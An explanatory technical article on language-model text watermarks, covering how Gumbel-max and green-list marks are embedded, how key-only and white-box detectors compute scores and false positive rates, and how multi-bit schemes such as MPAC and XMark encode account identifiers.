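# Who can verify a language model's text watermark: detection keys, model access and the root of trust

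## How a text watermark is embedded and read with a key

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's word choices. Readers cannot see it, and it adds no label or hidden characters to the text. Someone with the detection key, a secret number, can run a short calculation to check whether the words fit the pattern more closely than chance would predict. The provider, the company that runs the model and embeds the watermark, usually keeps the key to itself.

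The idea dates from 2022, when Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher on leave at OpenAI, described it in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. An OpenAI engineer built a prototype, but the company decided against using it at the time. Google later put a related method into its Gemini chatbot, and in August 2026 Anthropic announced that it would mark text from its Claude models to comply with EU law. Millions of people now receive marked text, but far fewer can check for the mark because of how it is embedded.

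### From probabilities to words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A separate step, sampling, draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Suppose the model assigns "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4. A random number determines which one appears, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time.

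The watermark leaves the probabilities unchanged but replaces the sampler's random number with the output of a pseudorandom function. This function turns a key and an input into a number that looks random, and the same key and input always give the same number. *Watermarking for Generative Models*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Mantri and Wang, 2026), requires that no efficient program without the key can distinguish the function from a truly random one with an advantage above 2^(−λ), where λ is a security parameter and the key is at least λ bits long. The function must also be quick to compute with the key.

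For a watermark, the input is the last few tokens of the text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), the paper on Google's method, combines the last four tokens with the key. The simulations in *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (2025) use seven. A shorter window makes the watermark more robust to editing, because changing one token spoils the numbers only for that token and the few that follow. But shorter windows also recur more often within a text, and a repeated window produces the same numbers.

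### The Gumbel-max method

Aaronson's method, which goes by the name Gumbel-max, is the simplest to follow in full. At each step the pseudorandom function gives every candidate token v a number r(v) between 0 and 1. Write p(v) for the probability that the model assigns to v. The sampler then picks the token with the largest value of

r(v)^(1/p(v))

The exponent reduces r(v) most for unlikely tokens. If a token has probability 0.01, its r(v) is raised to the hundredth power, so the result is close to zero unless r(v) was very close to 1. In the weather sentence, suppose the key gives "overcast" 0.5 and "grey" 0.7. "Overcast" gets 0.5^(1/0.6), about 0.32, and "grey" gets 0.7^(1/0.4), about 0.41, so "grey" is chosen. After a different run of words, the key might give "overcast" 0.8, which becomes about 0.69, and "overcast" would be chosen.

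This rule picks "overcast" 60% of the time, as Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) prove in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*. If r(v) is uniform between 0 and 1, then −ln r(v) follows an exponential distribution, the standard model of a waiting time, and dividing it by p(v) gives a waiting time with rate p(v). The token with the largest r(v)^(1/p(v)) has the shortest waiting time. In *TextSeal2*, a paper from Meta, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) describe this as a race in which each token runs a lane of random length at speed p(v), and a token with probability 0.6 finishes first in 60% of races.

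Each token's probability, averaged over all possible keys, equals the probability the model gave it. Researchers call schemes with this property distortion-free, and *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) reports that the watermarks now in production are of this kind. When Google tested its own distortion-free method across roughly 20 million live Gemini responses, the share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% between marked and unmarked answers, well within chance.

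With plain Gumbel-max, the key and the preceding words determine the next token, so a user who repeats a prompt gets the same answer. To avoid this, newer schemes add some fresh randomness, but the more they add, the weaker the watermark becomes.

### Testing a text

The detector cuts the finished text into tokens. For each one it recomputes r from the key and the few tokens before it, and it adds up the scores

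−ln(1 − r)

A token with r = 0.5 contributes 0.69 and one with r = 0.99 contributes 4.6. Marked text contains more tokens with high r than unmarked text does, so its sum tends to be higher.

This sum does not include the model's probabilities. They helped determine which token was chosen, but r depends only on the key and the neighbouring words. The detector therefore needs neither the model nor the prompt, which matters because the text to be checked rarely comes with its prompt. A reader of the blog post *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, by Aaronson, asked how detection could work without the prompt, and Aaronson replied that this was in some sense the main technical problem the scheme had solved.

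To decide how high the sum must be, statisticians start from a null hypothesis, the explanation that the evidence must rule out. Here, the null hypothesis is that the text has nothing to do with this key, because it was written by a person, an unmarked model, or a model marked under another key. In that case each r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each token scores 1 on average. For 200 tokens the sum averages 200, with a standard deviation of about 14, and its exact distribution is a gamma distribution.

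The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a sum at least as high as the observed one. For a single token it is 1 − r, as *Token-Level Attribution of Multi-Mode LLM Watermarks* (2026) points out. For 200 tokens, a sum of 230 has a p-value of about 0.02, so about one unmarked text in fifty would score at least that high by chance. A verifier, anyone who wants to know whether a text is watermarked, picks a threshold in advance. This threshold sets the false positive rate, the share of unmarked texts that the detector labels as marked. For 200 tokens, a threshold of about 247 gives a rate of 1 in 1,000.

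In a marked text of 200 tokens where every chosen token had probability 0.5, the sum averages 300. Fewer than one in a billion unmarked texts of that length would reach 300 by chance.

The p-value is the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high, not the probability that a person wrote the text. A university that tests 100,000 unmarked essays against the 247 threshold will flag about 100 of them, and if few of its students use the marked model, those 100 could be a large share of the essays it flags. A low sum doesn't show that a person wrote the text either, since text from another company's model scores like unmarked text.

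This test gives a yes-or-no answer. Such a mark is called a zero-bit watermark because it carries no message beyond its own presence. A multi-bit watermark also carries a message, such as an account number.

All of these figures assume that the scores of different tokens are independent, but in real text they are not. Fernandez and colleagues tested 100,000 unmarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens under each of ten keys. The detectors then in use relied on a normal approximation and produced far more false positives than their stated rates, partly because text repeats itself. One ordinary passage, full of repeated line breaks and list formatting, got a p-value of 10^(−21) under a different watermark because the same few tokens received the same score each time. When the detectors used exact distributions and counted each combination of window and token only once, the measured rates matched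 the theory in nearly every setting. The accuracy of a stated false positive rate therefore depends on how well the detector handles repeats, which an outsider cannot judge from the verdict alone.

### Predictable text and short text

The watermark can be embedded only where the model could have chosen more than one token. If one token has probability 1, it is chosen whatever its r is, so its r is as random as in human text. If two tokens have probability 0.5 each, the rule picks the one with the larger r, so the chosen token's r tends to be high. *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (2026) gives the exact distribution of the chosen token's r. Under that distribution, the r of a token chosen at probability 0.5 falls below one half only a quarter of the time, compared with half the time in unmarked text. Fernandez and colleagues derived the average score of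 a chosen token as the harmonic number of 1/p, which is 1 + 1/2 for p = 0.5. The table applies their formula to other probabilities.

| Probability of every chosen token | Average score per token | Average sum over 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 214 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 2.93 | 586 |

At 0.9, the average marked text falls well below 247 and is classified as unmarked. Real text mixes forced and free choices, and the proportion depends on the task. Anthropic's example of a forced choice is the title of Newton's *Principia*, where the next word can only be "Mathematica". Code that must be exact also leaves little room for a watermark, though comments and variable names leave some. A proofread essay is even harder to watermark, because nearly all the words are the writer's own and only the corrections can carry the mark.

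Longer passages are easier to detect because the expected gap between marked and unmarked sums grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the random spread grows only with its square root. If every token has probability 0.5, a marked passage of 20 tokens averages 30, but the threshold for 1 false alarm in 1,000 is about 37, so the detector misses most such passages. At around 50 tokens, the average marked passage just reaches the threshold. Aaronson's early estimate was that detection in actual GPT output would take a few hundred tokens.

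Sander and colleagues generated 200-token answers to everyday questions with Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, using five distortion-free watermarking methods tuned to leave the answers equally varied. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the detectors caught between 81% and 91% of the marked answers. Many providers speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large one accepts or rejects them. With speculative decoding, the detectors caught between 50% and 89%. Misses are therefore common even when the text is intact and the detector has the right key.

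### Two other ways to embed a mark

*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes green-list methods, which use the key and the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then raise the probabilities of the green tokens. The detector counts green tokens and tests whether there are more than expected by chance. Unlike Gumbel-max, green-list methods change the model's probabilities, which can lower the quality of the text somewhat.

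SynthID-Text, Google's method and the basis of Anthropic's, draws many candidate tokens from the model's distribution and puts them through a knockout tournament. Values of 0 or 1, computed with the key, decide each match. The detector averages these values over all tokens and tournament rounds, and the average is higher for watermarked text than for unmarked text.

### Metadata, style and stored records

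A watermark is one of several ways to trace machine-written text. Another is signed metadata, a cryptographically signed note attached to a file that records how the file was made. Anthropic attaches such notes to images under an open standard called C2PA, and any compatible tool can read them. Because the note is separate from the text, it is lost when someone pastes plain text into an email or a web form, whereas a watermark is copied along with the words.

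Style-based detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero work without a key. They look for phrasing typical of language models, so they can be tried on text from any model without the provider's cooperation. Their weakness is the false positive rate, which has to be measured on samples of human writing, whereas a watermark's rate follows from the arithmetic above, whoever the writer is. Dathathri and colleagues note that style detectors can have a higher false positive rate for some groups, including non-native speakers. They also expect the stylistic gap between human and model writing to narrow as models improve.

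Instead of watermarking, a provider could keep a copy of everything its model writes and check texts against those copies. Aaronson saw two problems with this. Answering outsiders' queries could reveal what other users had been doing with the model, and a match proves little when anyone would have produced the same text, such as a list of the first hundred primes.

### One key for writing and reading

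Several parties can be involved between generating a text and checking it. The provider runs the sampler and holds the key. An application developer builds a product on the provider's model and often controls its settings, which can affect the mark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that several older Claude models may not mark text reliably if the developer changes the temperature, which controls how random the draw is, or the cut-offs for unlikely tokens. The user writes the prompt and can edit the result or have another model paraphrase it, and paraphrasing usually destroys the mark. A reader gets only the finished text. So does an investigator, such as a university office or a court, who must also justify the finding to others.

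In the methods described here, the marking program and the detector share one key, so giving it to everyone who might want to verify a text would also let them forge the watermark. Anyone who can compute r for the tokens in a text can also compute it for every token that might come next, and so can compose new text that scores high. Gu and colleagues remark that a person could do this by hand. *Token-Level Attribution of Multi-Mode LLM Watermarks* describes the key as "shared by the model provider and the verifier", which is a natural assumption in a statistics paper but a problem in a dispute, because the verifier could forge the evidence. A verifier without the key can only submit the text to the provider's detector and trust the answer.

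## White-box detection under teacher forcing and detection with the key alone

The provider has the model as well as the key, and running the model over a suspect text makes the test much stronger. The model's probabilities show which tokens were forced and which were free choices. The key-only score gives both the same weight, because r does not contain this information. Researchers often call a test that uses the probabilities white-box detection, but they also use "white-box" and "black-box" for several other things.

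### What white-box and black-box mean

*Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2025) defines white-box access as the ability to compute a text's log-probabilities under the model, which usually only the model's owner can do. It calls detection with this access first-party and detection without it third-party. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2026) instead uses "white-box" and "black-box" to describe access when embedding a watermark. Its scheme lets customers with black-box access, who can only request texts through an API, add a watermark. *Enhancing Watermarking Quality for LLMs via Contextual Generation States Awareness* (2025) describes its watermarking as white-box even though its detector gets neither the model nor the prompt.

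Milis and colleagues use the terms black-box, gray-box and white-box to describe what a detector returns. A black-box detector returns a yes or no, a gray-box detector returns a p-value, and a white-box detector returns the score of every token, which an attacker can use to guide edits.

Some other papers examine a suspect model rather than a suspect text. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) traces leaked copies of a model to the licensee who leaked them. Its white-box investigator inspects the copy's weights and internal routing, and its black-box investigator reads the copy's output probabilities, which would count as white-box access in Bahri and Wieting's detection paper. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model was trained on another model's watermarked output, and its black-box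 verifier sees only the texts the suspect model writes. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) uses "black-box" for a third party that checks a watermark with the help of a proxy model.

From here on, white-box detection means detection with the key and the model's next-token probabilities for the text. Key-only detection, which many papers call black-box or model-free, uses the key and the text but not the model. Query access means being able to submit texts to someone else's detector and see the results.

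| Party | Has the key | Has the model's probabilities | Can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Yes | Yes | White-box or key-only detection |
| Auditor who received the key | Yes | No | Key-only detection |
| Outsider with a copy of an open model | No | Yes | No keyed test, only a check of how typical the text is of the model |
| User of an online detector | No | No | Queries |

### Recovering the probabilities

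In white-box detection, the verifier first splits the text into tokens with the model's own tokeniser. If the verifier has the prompt, they put it before the text, along with any system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model, which users often cannot see).

The verifier then runs the model over the whole sequence. At each position the model computes probabilities for the next token, as it does when writing, but without sampling. The verifier records the probability p of the token that actually comes next in the text, and the model continues from that token even if it would have chosen another. This is called teacher forcing, a term from training, where a model also predicts each token from the correct preceding ones. For example, if the model would have continued "The weather today was cold and" with "overcast" 60% of the time and "grey" 40% of the time, and the text has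 "grey", the verifier records 0.4. Because the whole text already exists, the model can process all positions in parallel, which is faster than generating a text of the same length.

The verifier also recomputes r for each token from the key, as in key-only detection. It then uses r and p to compute the token's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of this value of r if the text is marked divided by its probability if the text is not.

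In unmarked text every value of r between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so its density is 1. *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* derives the density for marked text from the race between tokens. Suppose a token with probability p has drawn the value r. It wins only if every other token v drew a value below r^(p(v)/p). The chance of that is the product of these limits, and since the other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p, the product is r^((1−p)/p), or r^(1/p − 1). Dividing by p, the token's overall chance of winning, gives the density of r among the cases where this token won. The likelihood ratio for the token is therefore

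(1/p) · r^(1/p − 1)

The table compares it with the key-only score, −ln(1 − r), which is the same for every p.

| Probability p of the token | Ratio if r = 0.9 | Ratio if r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 1.98 |
| 0.1 | 3.87 | 9.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.003 | 37 |
| *Key-only score, any p* | *2.30* | *4.61* |

A ratio of 1 means that the token is no evidence either way. The ratio is close to 1 at p = 0.99, because the model would have written the token almost regardless of the key, yet the token still adds 2.30 to the key-only sum. At p = 0.01, the two tests can even point to opposite conclusions about whether the text is marked. Such an improbable token is usually chosen only when r is very close to 1, so r = 0.9 is about 300 times less likely in marked text than in unmarked text, but it still raises the key-only sum.

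The verifier multiplies the ratios of all tokens or, equivalently, adds their logarithms. *Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (Li, Liu and Li, 2025) leaves out the part of each logarithm that does not depend on r and adds up ((1 − p)/p) · ln r over the tokens. The weight (1 − p)/p is about 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99, 1 for a token with probability 0.5, and 99 for a token with probability 0.01. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false positive rate detects more marked texts, provided that the probabilities are right.

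### Wrong probabilities and false positives

If the verifier's probabilities are wrong, the test misses more marked texts but does not necessarily flag more unmarked ones. In unmarked text, r is uniform whatever p is, so the verifier can work out how the weighted sum would be distributed by chance with these weights. Li, Liu and Li do this with a randomization test, scoring the text under the real key and many random keys. The p-value is the share of all these keys, including the real one, whose score is at least as high as the real key's. A p-value of 1 in 1,000 requires at least 999 random keys. The model needs to run only once because its probabilities do not depend on the key.

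*Predictive Likelihood Ratios* gives a threshold that needs no simulation. The probability that the product of the ratios ever reaches 1,000 in unmarked text is at most 1 in 1,000. This holds even if the verifier checks the product after every token and stops once it is high enough, which would inflate the false positive rate of an ordinary test. Both guarantees depend on fresh key randomness at every position, so repeated phrases need the same care as in key-only detection.

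### A worked example

For example, a marked text might have 200 tokens, 100 of which the model gave probability 0.5 and the other 100 probability 1. The verifier accepts a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

The threshold for key-only detection is about 247. Free tokens score 1.5 on average and forced tokens score 1, so the total score of a marked text averages 250, with a standard deviation of 15. Because this average is barely above the threshold, the detector finds about 58% of marked texts.

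In white-box detection, the 100 forced tokens each have a ratio of exactly 1, so they don't affect the product. Each free token has the ratio 2r, so the product is large when the sum of −ln r over those tokens is small. Li, Liu and Li state that −ln r is exponentially distributed, with mean 1 in unmarked text and mean p in marked text. The sum over 100 free tokens therefore averages 100 in unmarked text, with a standard deviation of 10, and 50 in marked text, with a standard deviation of 5. With a threshold of about 72, white-box detection wrongly flags only 1 unmarked text in 1,000 and misses only about 1 marked text in 20,000.

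Two intermediate tests show where the improvement comes from.

| Test | Marked texts found |
|---|---|
| Key-only, sum of −ln(1 − r) over all tokens | 58% |
| Key-only, sum of ln r over all tokens | 79% |
| Sum of −ln(1 − r) over the free tokens only | 93% |
| White-box likelihood ratio | over 99.9% |

Knowing which tokens were free is enough to raise detection from 58% to 93%. But an auditor with only the key could reach 79% by adding up ln r instead. The ln r score suits this text because every free token has probability 0.5, but −ln(1 − r) is better for text with many improbable tokens. Li, Liu and Li found no significant difference between the two scores when they used them to locate watermarked passages in longer texts.

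### Better tests without the model

Part of the gap comes from the choice of score, so several researchers have looked for better key-only tests. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (Lattimore, 2026) replaces −ln(1 − r) with 1/√(1 − r), up to a cap. This gives more weight to values of r very close to 1. For example, a token with r = 0.99 scores about seven times as much as one with r = 0.5.

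The improvement is largest for predictable text. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens at every step and gives the less likely one probability β. Aaronson's guarantee for the usual score requires a number of tokens proportional to 1/H², where H is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the choice is. Lattimore's requires a number proportional to 1/(β(1 − β)), apart from a logarithmic factor. If β drops from 0.1 to 0.01, the required length grows about 34-fold under Aaronson's guarantee and about 9-fold under Lattimore's. Lattimore also proves that no scheme whose detector works without the model can do much better, assuming that the next-token distributions are independent draws from a common source. The constants in these bounds are too loose to predict how many tokens a real detector would need.

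*Predictive Likelihood Ratios* keeps the likelihood ratio but averages it over many possible probabilities instead of using the true ones. In tests on two open models, this average beat a simpler version of the same idea in all eight settings where there was room to improve, but the best existing key-only score usually outperformed it.

In *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) start from the problem that a provider may refuse to share the model's probabilities. They study a green-list watermark that preserves those probabilities on average, in texts where users have replaced most of the marked tokens. Suppose that in a text of n tokens, the share still carrying the mark shrinks as n^(−a) and the signal in each marked token shrinks as n^(−b). As n grows, the likelihood ratio can detect the mark if a + 2b is less than 1. Higher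 criticism, which needs only the key and tests for an excess of unusual values instead of a high total, succeeds under the same condition. A plain sum works only if a + b is less than 1/2.

If 100 of 10,000 tokens remain marked, a is 0.5, so higher criticism can still work in this limit while a plain sum cannot. But in the experiments the plain sum was more robust, especially on short texts, so the theory is of little use for predicting detection in an email or a single paragraph.

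### What breaks white-box detection

The most common problem is a missing prompt, which even the provider may not have kept. Without the prompt, the model can assign very different probabilities to the same words. For example, if a user asks for a letter to a Mr Okafor, the model gives that name a probability close to 1 when it has the request, but a very low one otherwise.

In the worked example, suppose that 10 of the 100 forced tokens are names and numbers from the prompt, and that the model, run without the prompt, gives each of them probability 0.1. Each one's weight in the sum rises from 0 to 9, compared with 1 for each free token. Those 10 tokens carry no watermark, so they add only noise. Even if every other probability is right, detection falls from practically 100% to about 23%, below the 58% for the usual key-only score. The false positive rate stays at 1 in 1,000 because the verifier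 computes the threshold from the same wrong weights.

Many detectors run the model with an empty prompt. Bahri and Wieting call this standard practice incorrect, because the right likelihood is an average over all the prompts that users might have sent. They still use the empty prompt because they aim to combine existing detectors, not devise new ones. Li, Liu and Li defend an empty prompt for finding the watermarked parts of a longer text. They test short segments and use the preceding words as the prompt, so only the first segment lacks context. Their defense is plausible when a model continues a news article, as in their experiments, but less so when a model answers a question, because details from the question can come up anywhere in the answer.

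The sampling settings matter too, because the p in the formula is the probability after the provider has applied the temperature and any cut-off for unlikely tokens. A verifier cannot read either setting from the finished text. At a temperature of 0.5, the sampler squares the model's probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so "overcast" and "grey" go from 0.6 and 0.4 to about 0.69 and 0.31. A strict cut-off could remove "grey" altogether, leaving "overcast" as the only option.

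The verifier also needs the right version of the model. A provider with ten versions in use must run the text through all ten and hold each test to a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000 to keep the overall rate at 1 in 1,000. If it has deleted the weights of a retired model, it can still run key-only detection on old texts but can no longer recover the exact probabilities.

Even with the right model, the detector's tokens may differ from those the model generated. Text copied from a web page doesn't carry its original token boundaries, so the detector has to tokenise it again, and a word generated as two tokens may become one. Bahri and Wieting reproduce this by converting every generated text to plain text and retokenising it before scoring. A mismatch harms both key-only and white-box detection because r depends on the tokens, but in white-box detection it also makes the probabilities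 wrong.

Editing is a bigger threat to the strict likelihood ratio than to the key-only sum. In the worked example, the token ratios of a typical marked text multiply to about 240 million in favour of the watermark. Suppose a user replaces one word with another that has r = 0.5 and to which the model gave probability 0.01. The ratio for that token is about 10^(−28), which outweighs the evidence from the rest of the text. It is so small because the formula assumes that the model wrote every word, and the marked model would almost never have chosen this one with such a low r.

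A practical detector therefore has to allow for edits. If it assumes that a person replaced each token with probability 0.1, the ratio for a token becomes 0.9 times the original ratio plus 0.1. This ratio never falls below 0.1, so one replaced token reduces the evidence at most tenfold.

Rounding differences are usually harmless by comparison. The same model can produce slightly different probabilities on different hardware because the order of the arithmetic affects rounding. If p comes out as 0.51 instead of 0.50, the ratio at r = 0.9 changes only from 1.80 to 1.77. Rounding matters more for watermarks that mark a token only when its entropy exceeds a fixed limit, since a tiny difference can move a token across it.

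White-box detection also takes far more computation than detection with the key alone. Key-only detection of a Gumbel-max watermark evaluates the pseudorandom function once per token, which a laptop can do. Teacher forcing 200 tokens through a model with 70 billion parameters takes roughly 28 trillion arithmetic operations, plus the work of reading the prompt, and requires hardware with enough memory to hold the model. *Enhancing Watermarking Quality* cites this computation and the missing prompt as the reasons for leaving the model out of detection.

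### Measured gains from model access

Both approaches date from the first wave of watermarking papers. In 2023, Hu and colleagues published an unbiased watermark whose likelihood-ratio detector needs the model's probabilities. Wu and colleagues then proposed a distribution-preserving watermark that they called "accessible" because anyone with the key can detect it without the model or the prompt.

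*Low-Entropy Watermark Detection via Bayes' Rule Derived Detector* (Huang, Su et al., 2025) gives the most detailed comparison. It uses green-list watermarks, for which the likelihood ratio has a different formula but works in a similar way. A green token is stronger evidence of the watermark when the model was less likely to write a green one anyway, but plain counting gives every green token the same weight. Suppose the watermark adds 2 to the raw score, or logit, of every green token. A green token then adds 1.72 to the log-likelihood ratio if green tokens had a combined probability of 5% without the watermark, but only 0.04 if they had 95%.

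Their example is a line of Python in which the usual test for an even number, "n % 2 == 0", becomes "n % 2 < 1". The code works either way, but programmers rarely write the second version, so that one token is very informative if the watermark pushed the model into choosing it. Some earlier detectors would nearly ignore it because they give little weight to places where the model had an obvious first choice.

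Huang and colleagues tested the detectors on school maths problems (GSM8K) and two sets of Python tasks (HumanEval and MBPP). The table shows the share of watermarked texts the detectors found at a 1% false positive rate. In the last column, a generic prompt replaces the original.

| Task and model | Key-only count | Likelihood ratio, original prompt | Likelihood ratio, generic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
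| GSM8K, DeepSeekMath-7B | 8% | 91% | 27% |
| HumanEval, StarCoder2-7B | 11% | 64% | 30% |
| MBPP, StarCoder2-7B | 8% | 44% | 29% |

Access to the model turns a nearly useless test for maths answers into a good one, but most of that gain disappears without the original prompt. The loss was even greater for SWEET, a watermark that marks only the tokens where the model's prediction is uncertain: the likelihood ratio detected 93% of the maths answers with the prompt and 13% without it. This is probably because a detector without the prompt gets wrong estimates of where the model was uncertain, and so checks the wrong tokens for the mark.

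How much model access helps depends on how predictable the text is. When Llama2-7B, a general-purpose model, answered the same maths problems under the ordinary green-list watermark, key-only counting found 73% of the watermarked answers and the likelihood ratio found 91%. On news text from the same model, counting found 99.6%, so there was almost no room for improvement. A teacher checking homework usually has the question and could supply the prompt, but someone who suspects that a program contains copied code usually cannot, as Huang and colleagues note. In their tests, the missing prompt mattered less as texts grew longer.

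They also renamed half of the variables in each marked Python function. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100, the likelihood ratio then detected 15% of the marked programs, key-only counting detected 6%, and a detector that weights tokens by entropy detected 16%. At 5 in 100, the likelihood ratio was clearly ahead again, with 47% against 30%.

Li, Li and Zhang (2025), in *A Likelihood Based Approach for Watermark Detection*, report a similar benefit for distortion-free watermarks. On short, unedited texts, combining the key with next-token probabilities from Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B raised the share of marked texts detected by an average of about 65% over the baseline.

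A verifier who cannot run the original model may use a surrogate, usually a smaller model that estimates the probabilities. Huang and colleagues suggest this as a way to save computing. The estimates can be quite poor and still help, as long as they separate free tokens from forced ones. In the worked example, if a surrogate gives the free tokens probability 0.8 instead of 0.5 and the forced ones 0.9 instead of 1, white-box detection still finds more than 99% of the marked texts. However, a surrogate does not replace a missing prompt, and if it has a different tokeniser, its probabilities do not line up with the tokens for which the key gives r.

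If the model is open, the verifier may not need a surrogate, because the verifier can download the weights. *OpenStamp* (2026) builds its watermark into the weights of an open model's final layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for each token. Its detector uses a log-likelihood ratio.

Providers can also improve detection by combining the watermark score with a style classifier trained on the model's texts. When Bahri and Wieting did this, accuracy rose from 75% to over 95% on the 20% of prompts that left the model the least freedom. The classifier needs neither the prompt nor the model's probabilities, but the verifier has to measure the combined test's false positive rate, as with any style detector. Bahri and Wieting also tried running the watermark test first, because it takes less computation, and using the classifier only on texts that the watermark test did not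 flag.

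## How an identifier of many bits is written into text and decoded

The tests described so far show at most that a provider's model wrote a text, so any user of that model could be the source. To narrow the search, the provider can embed an identifier in the text with a multi-bit watermark. The identifier is the watermark's message, a string of bits that a decoder reads back from the words.

A message of b bits can take 2^b values, so its length depends on what the provider wants to name.

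| What the message names | Number to tell apart | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | 16 | 4 |
| Model version | 64 | 6 |
| Application customer (a company that builds on the model) | 1 million | 20 |
| Account | 1 billion | 30 |
| Session (one conversation), at 1,000 per account | 1 trillion | 40 |

These identifiers are only numbers, which the provider has to look up in its own table of accounts. Encoding names would take more bits. Yoo, Ahn and Kwak (2023), in *Advancing Beyond Identification*, estimate that even a five-character username needs at least 35 bits.

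### Positions, coloured lists and votes

Yoo and colleagues' method, MPAC (multi-bit watermark via position allocation), extends the green-list watermark. Later papers routinely use it as a baseline. With an 8-bit message it works like this:

1. The provider cuts the message into four positions of two bits each. The message 11 01 00 10 becomes the digits 3, 1, 0 and 2.
2. Before each new token, a pseudorandom function of the key and the preceding token picks one of the four positions.
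3. The function's output also determines how to shuffle the vocabulary and split it into four equal lists, numbered 0 to 3, which the paper draws in four colours.
4. The sampler adds 2 to the logit of every token in the list that matches the digit at the chosen position, and then draws a token as usual.

In the earlier weather sentence, the next word is "overcast" or "grey". Suppose the function picks the second position, where the digit is 1, and that "grey" is in list 1 and "overcast" in list 3. Adding 2 to the logit of "grey" multiplies its weight by about 7.4, so its probability rises from 40% to 83%.

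The decoder needs the key and the text but not the model. For each token it recomputes the position and the four lists, finds the list that contains the token, and records one vote for that list's number at that position. "Grey" is a vote for digit 1 at the second position. After the last token, the decoder takes the digit with the most votes at each position and joins the digits into the message.

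The same idea works with Gumbel-max. Yoo and colleagues suggest giving each position a single bit and using the usual r if the bit is 0 and 1 − r if it is 1. The decoder then checks whether r or 1 − r fits the chosen tokens better.

MPAC was tested on news articles continued by Llama-2-7B, an open model. In texts of 250 tokens, its bit accuracy, the share of bits that the decoder gets right, was 98.6% for 8-bit messages, 95.1% for 16 bits, 90.0% for 24 bits and 87.1% for 32 bits. Guessing would give 50%.

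Bit accuracy overstates how useful a scheme is, because a message with one wrong bit points to a different account. Even with 8-bit messages, 7.1% contained at least one error, although 98.6% of the bits were right. At 87.1% bit accuracy, a 32-bit message contains about four wrong bits on average.

### How much text a message needs

A simplified example shows how text length and message length interact. Suppose a text has 200 tokens and carries 8 bits in four positions, so each position gets 50 tokens. The mark is weak, so each token falls in the right list with probability 0.4 and in each of the three wrong lists with probability 0.2. MPAC's boost would put 71% of tokens in the right list if all four lists were equally likely beforehand, but in predictable text the boost often fails to change the model's choice.

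At each position, the right list gets 20 votes on average and each wrong list gets 10. The right list's lead over any one wrong list averages 10 votes, with a standard deviation of about 5.3. Under a normal approximation, that wrong list gets more votes than the right one about 3% of the time. Adding the chances for the three wrong lists (a union bound) gives an error rate of at most 9% per position. All four positions are then right about 7 times in 10.

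With 400 tokens, the average lead doubles to 20 votes but its standard deviation rises only to 7.5. The error rate per position drops to about 1%, and the whole message is decoded correctly just over 95% of the time.

A 32-bit message is too long to recover reliably from 200 tokens. Its 16 positions get 12 or 13 tokens each, so the right list averages 5 votes and each wrong list averages 2.5. If the right list got the most votes two times in three, about 78% of the bits would be right, but all 16 positions would be right in only about one text in 650.

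In practice, the positions don't get equal shares of the text. Yoo and colleagues found that the four positions received between 20% and 32% of the tokens when the function used only one preceding token. The shares are uneven because a common word precedes many tokens, and the function assigns all of them to the same position.

### XMark

At each step, MPAC favours only the quarter of the vocabulary on the list that matches the message, which can push the model towards words it would rarely choose. *XMARK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead favours every list except the matching one, and its decoder looks for the list with the fewest tokens in the text. This distorts the text less but weakens the mark.

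To recover some of the lost signal, XMark shuffles and splits the vocabulary twice, with two keys. It favours only the tokens outside the message's list in both splits, about 56% of the vocabulary. Each token then gives the decoder up to two observations instead of one. The table shows the share of bits that MPAC and XMark decoded correctly when Llama-2-7B continued news articles or essays.

| Message | Text | MPAC | XMark |
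|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | News, 150 tokens | 94.0% | 98.8% |
| 8 bits | News, 300 tokens | 98.3% | 100% |
| 16 bits | Essays, 150 tokens | 85.9% | 92.6% |
| 16 bits | Essays, 300 tokens | 92.9% | 97.8% |
| 32 bits | Essays, 150 tokens | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| 32 bits | Essays, 300 tokens | 83.2% | 91.3% |
| 64 bits | News, 1,000 tokens | 85.8% | 93.0% |

Accuracy depends on the kind of text as well as its length. When the chat version of the same model summarised articles, a task that leaves it less choice of words, XMark correctly decoded only 74.8% of the bits of an 8-bit message in 150 tokens, and 89.5% in 300. For a 16-bit message in a translation from German, it correctly decoded 64.6%.

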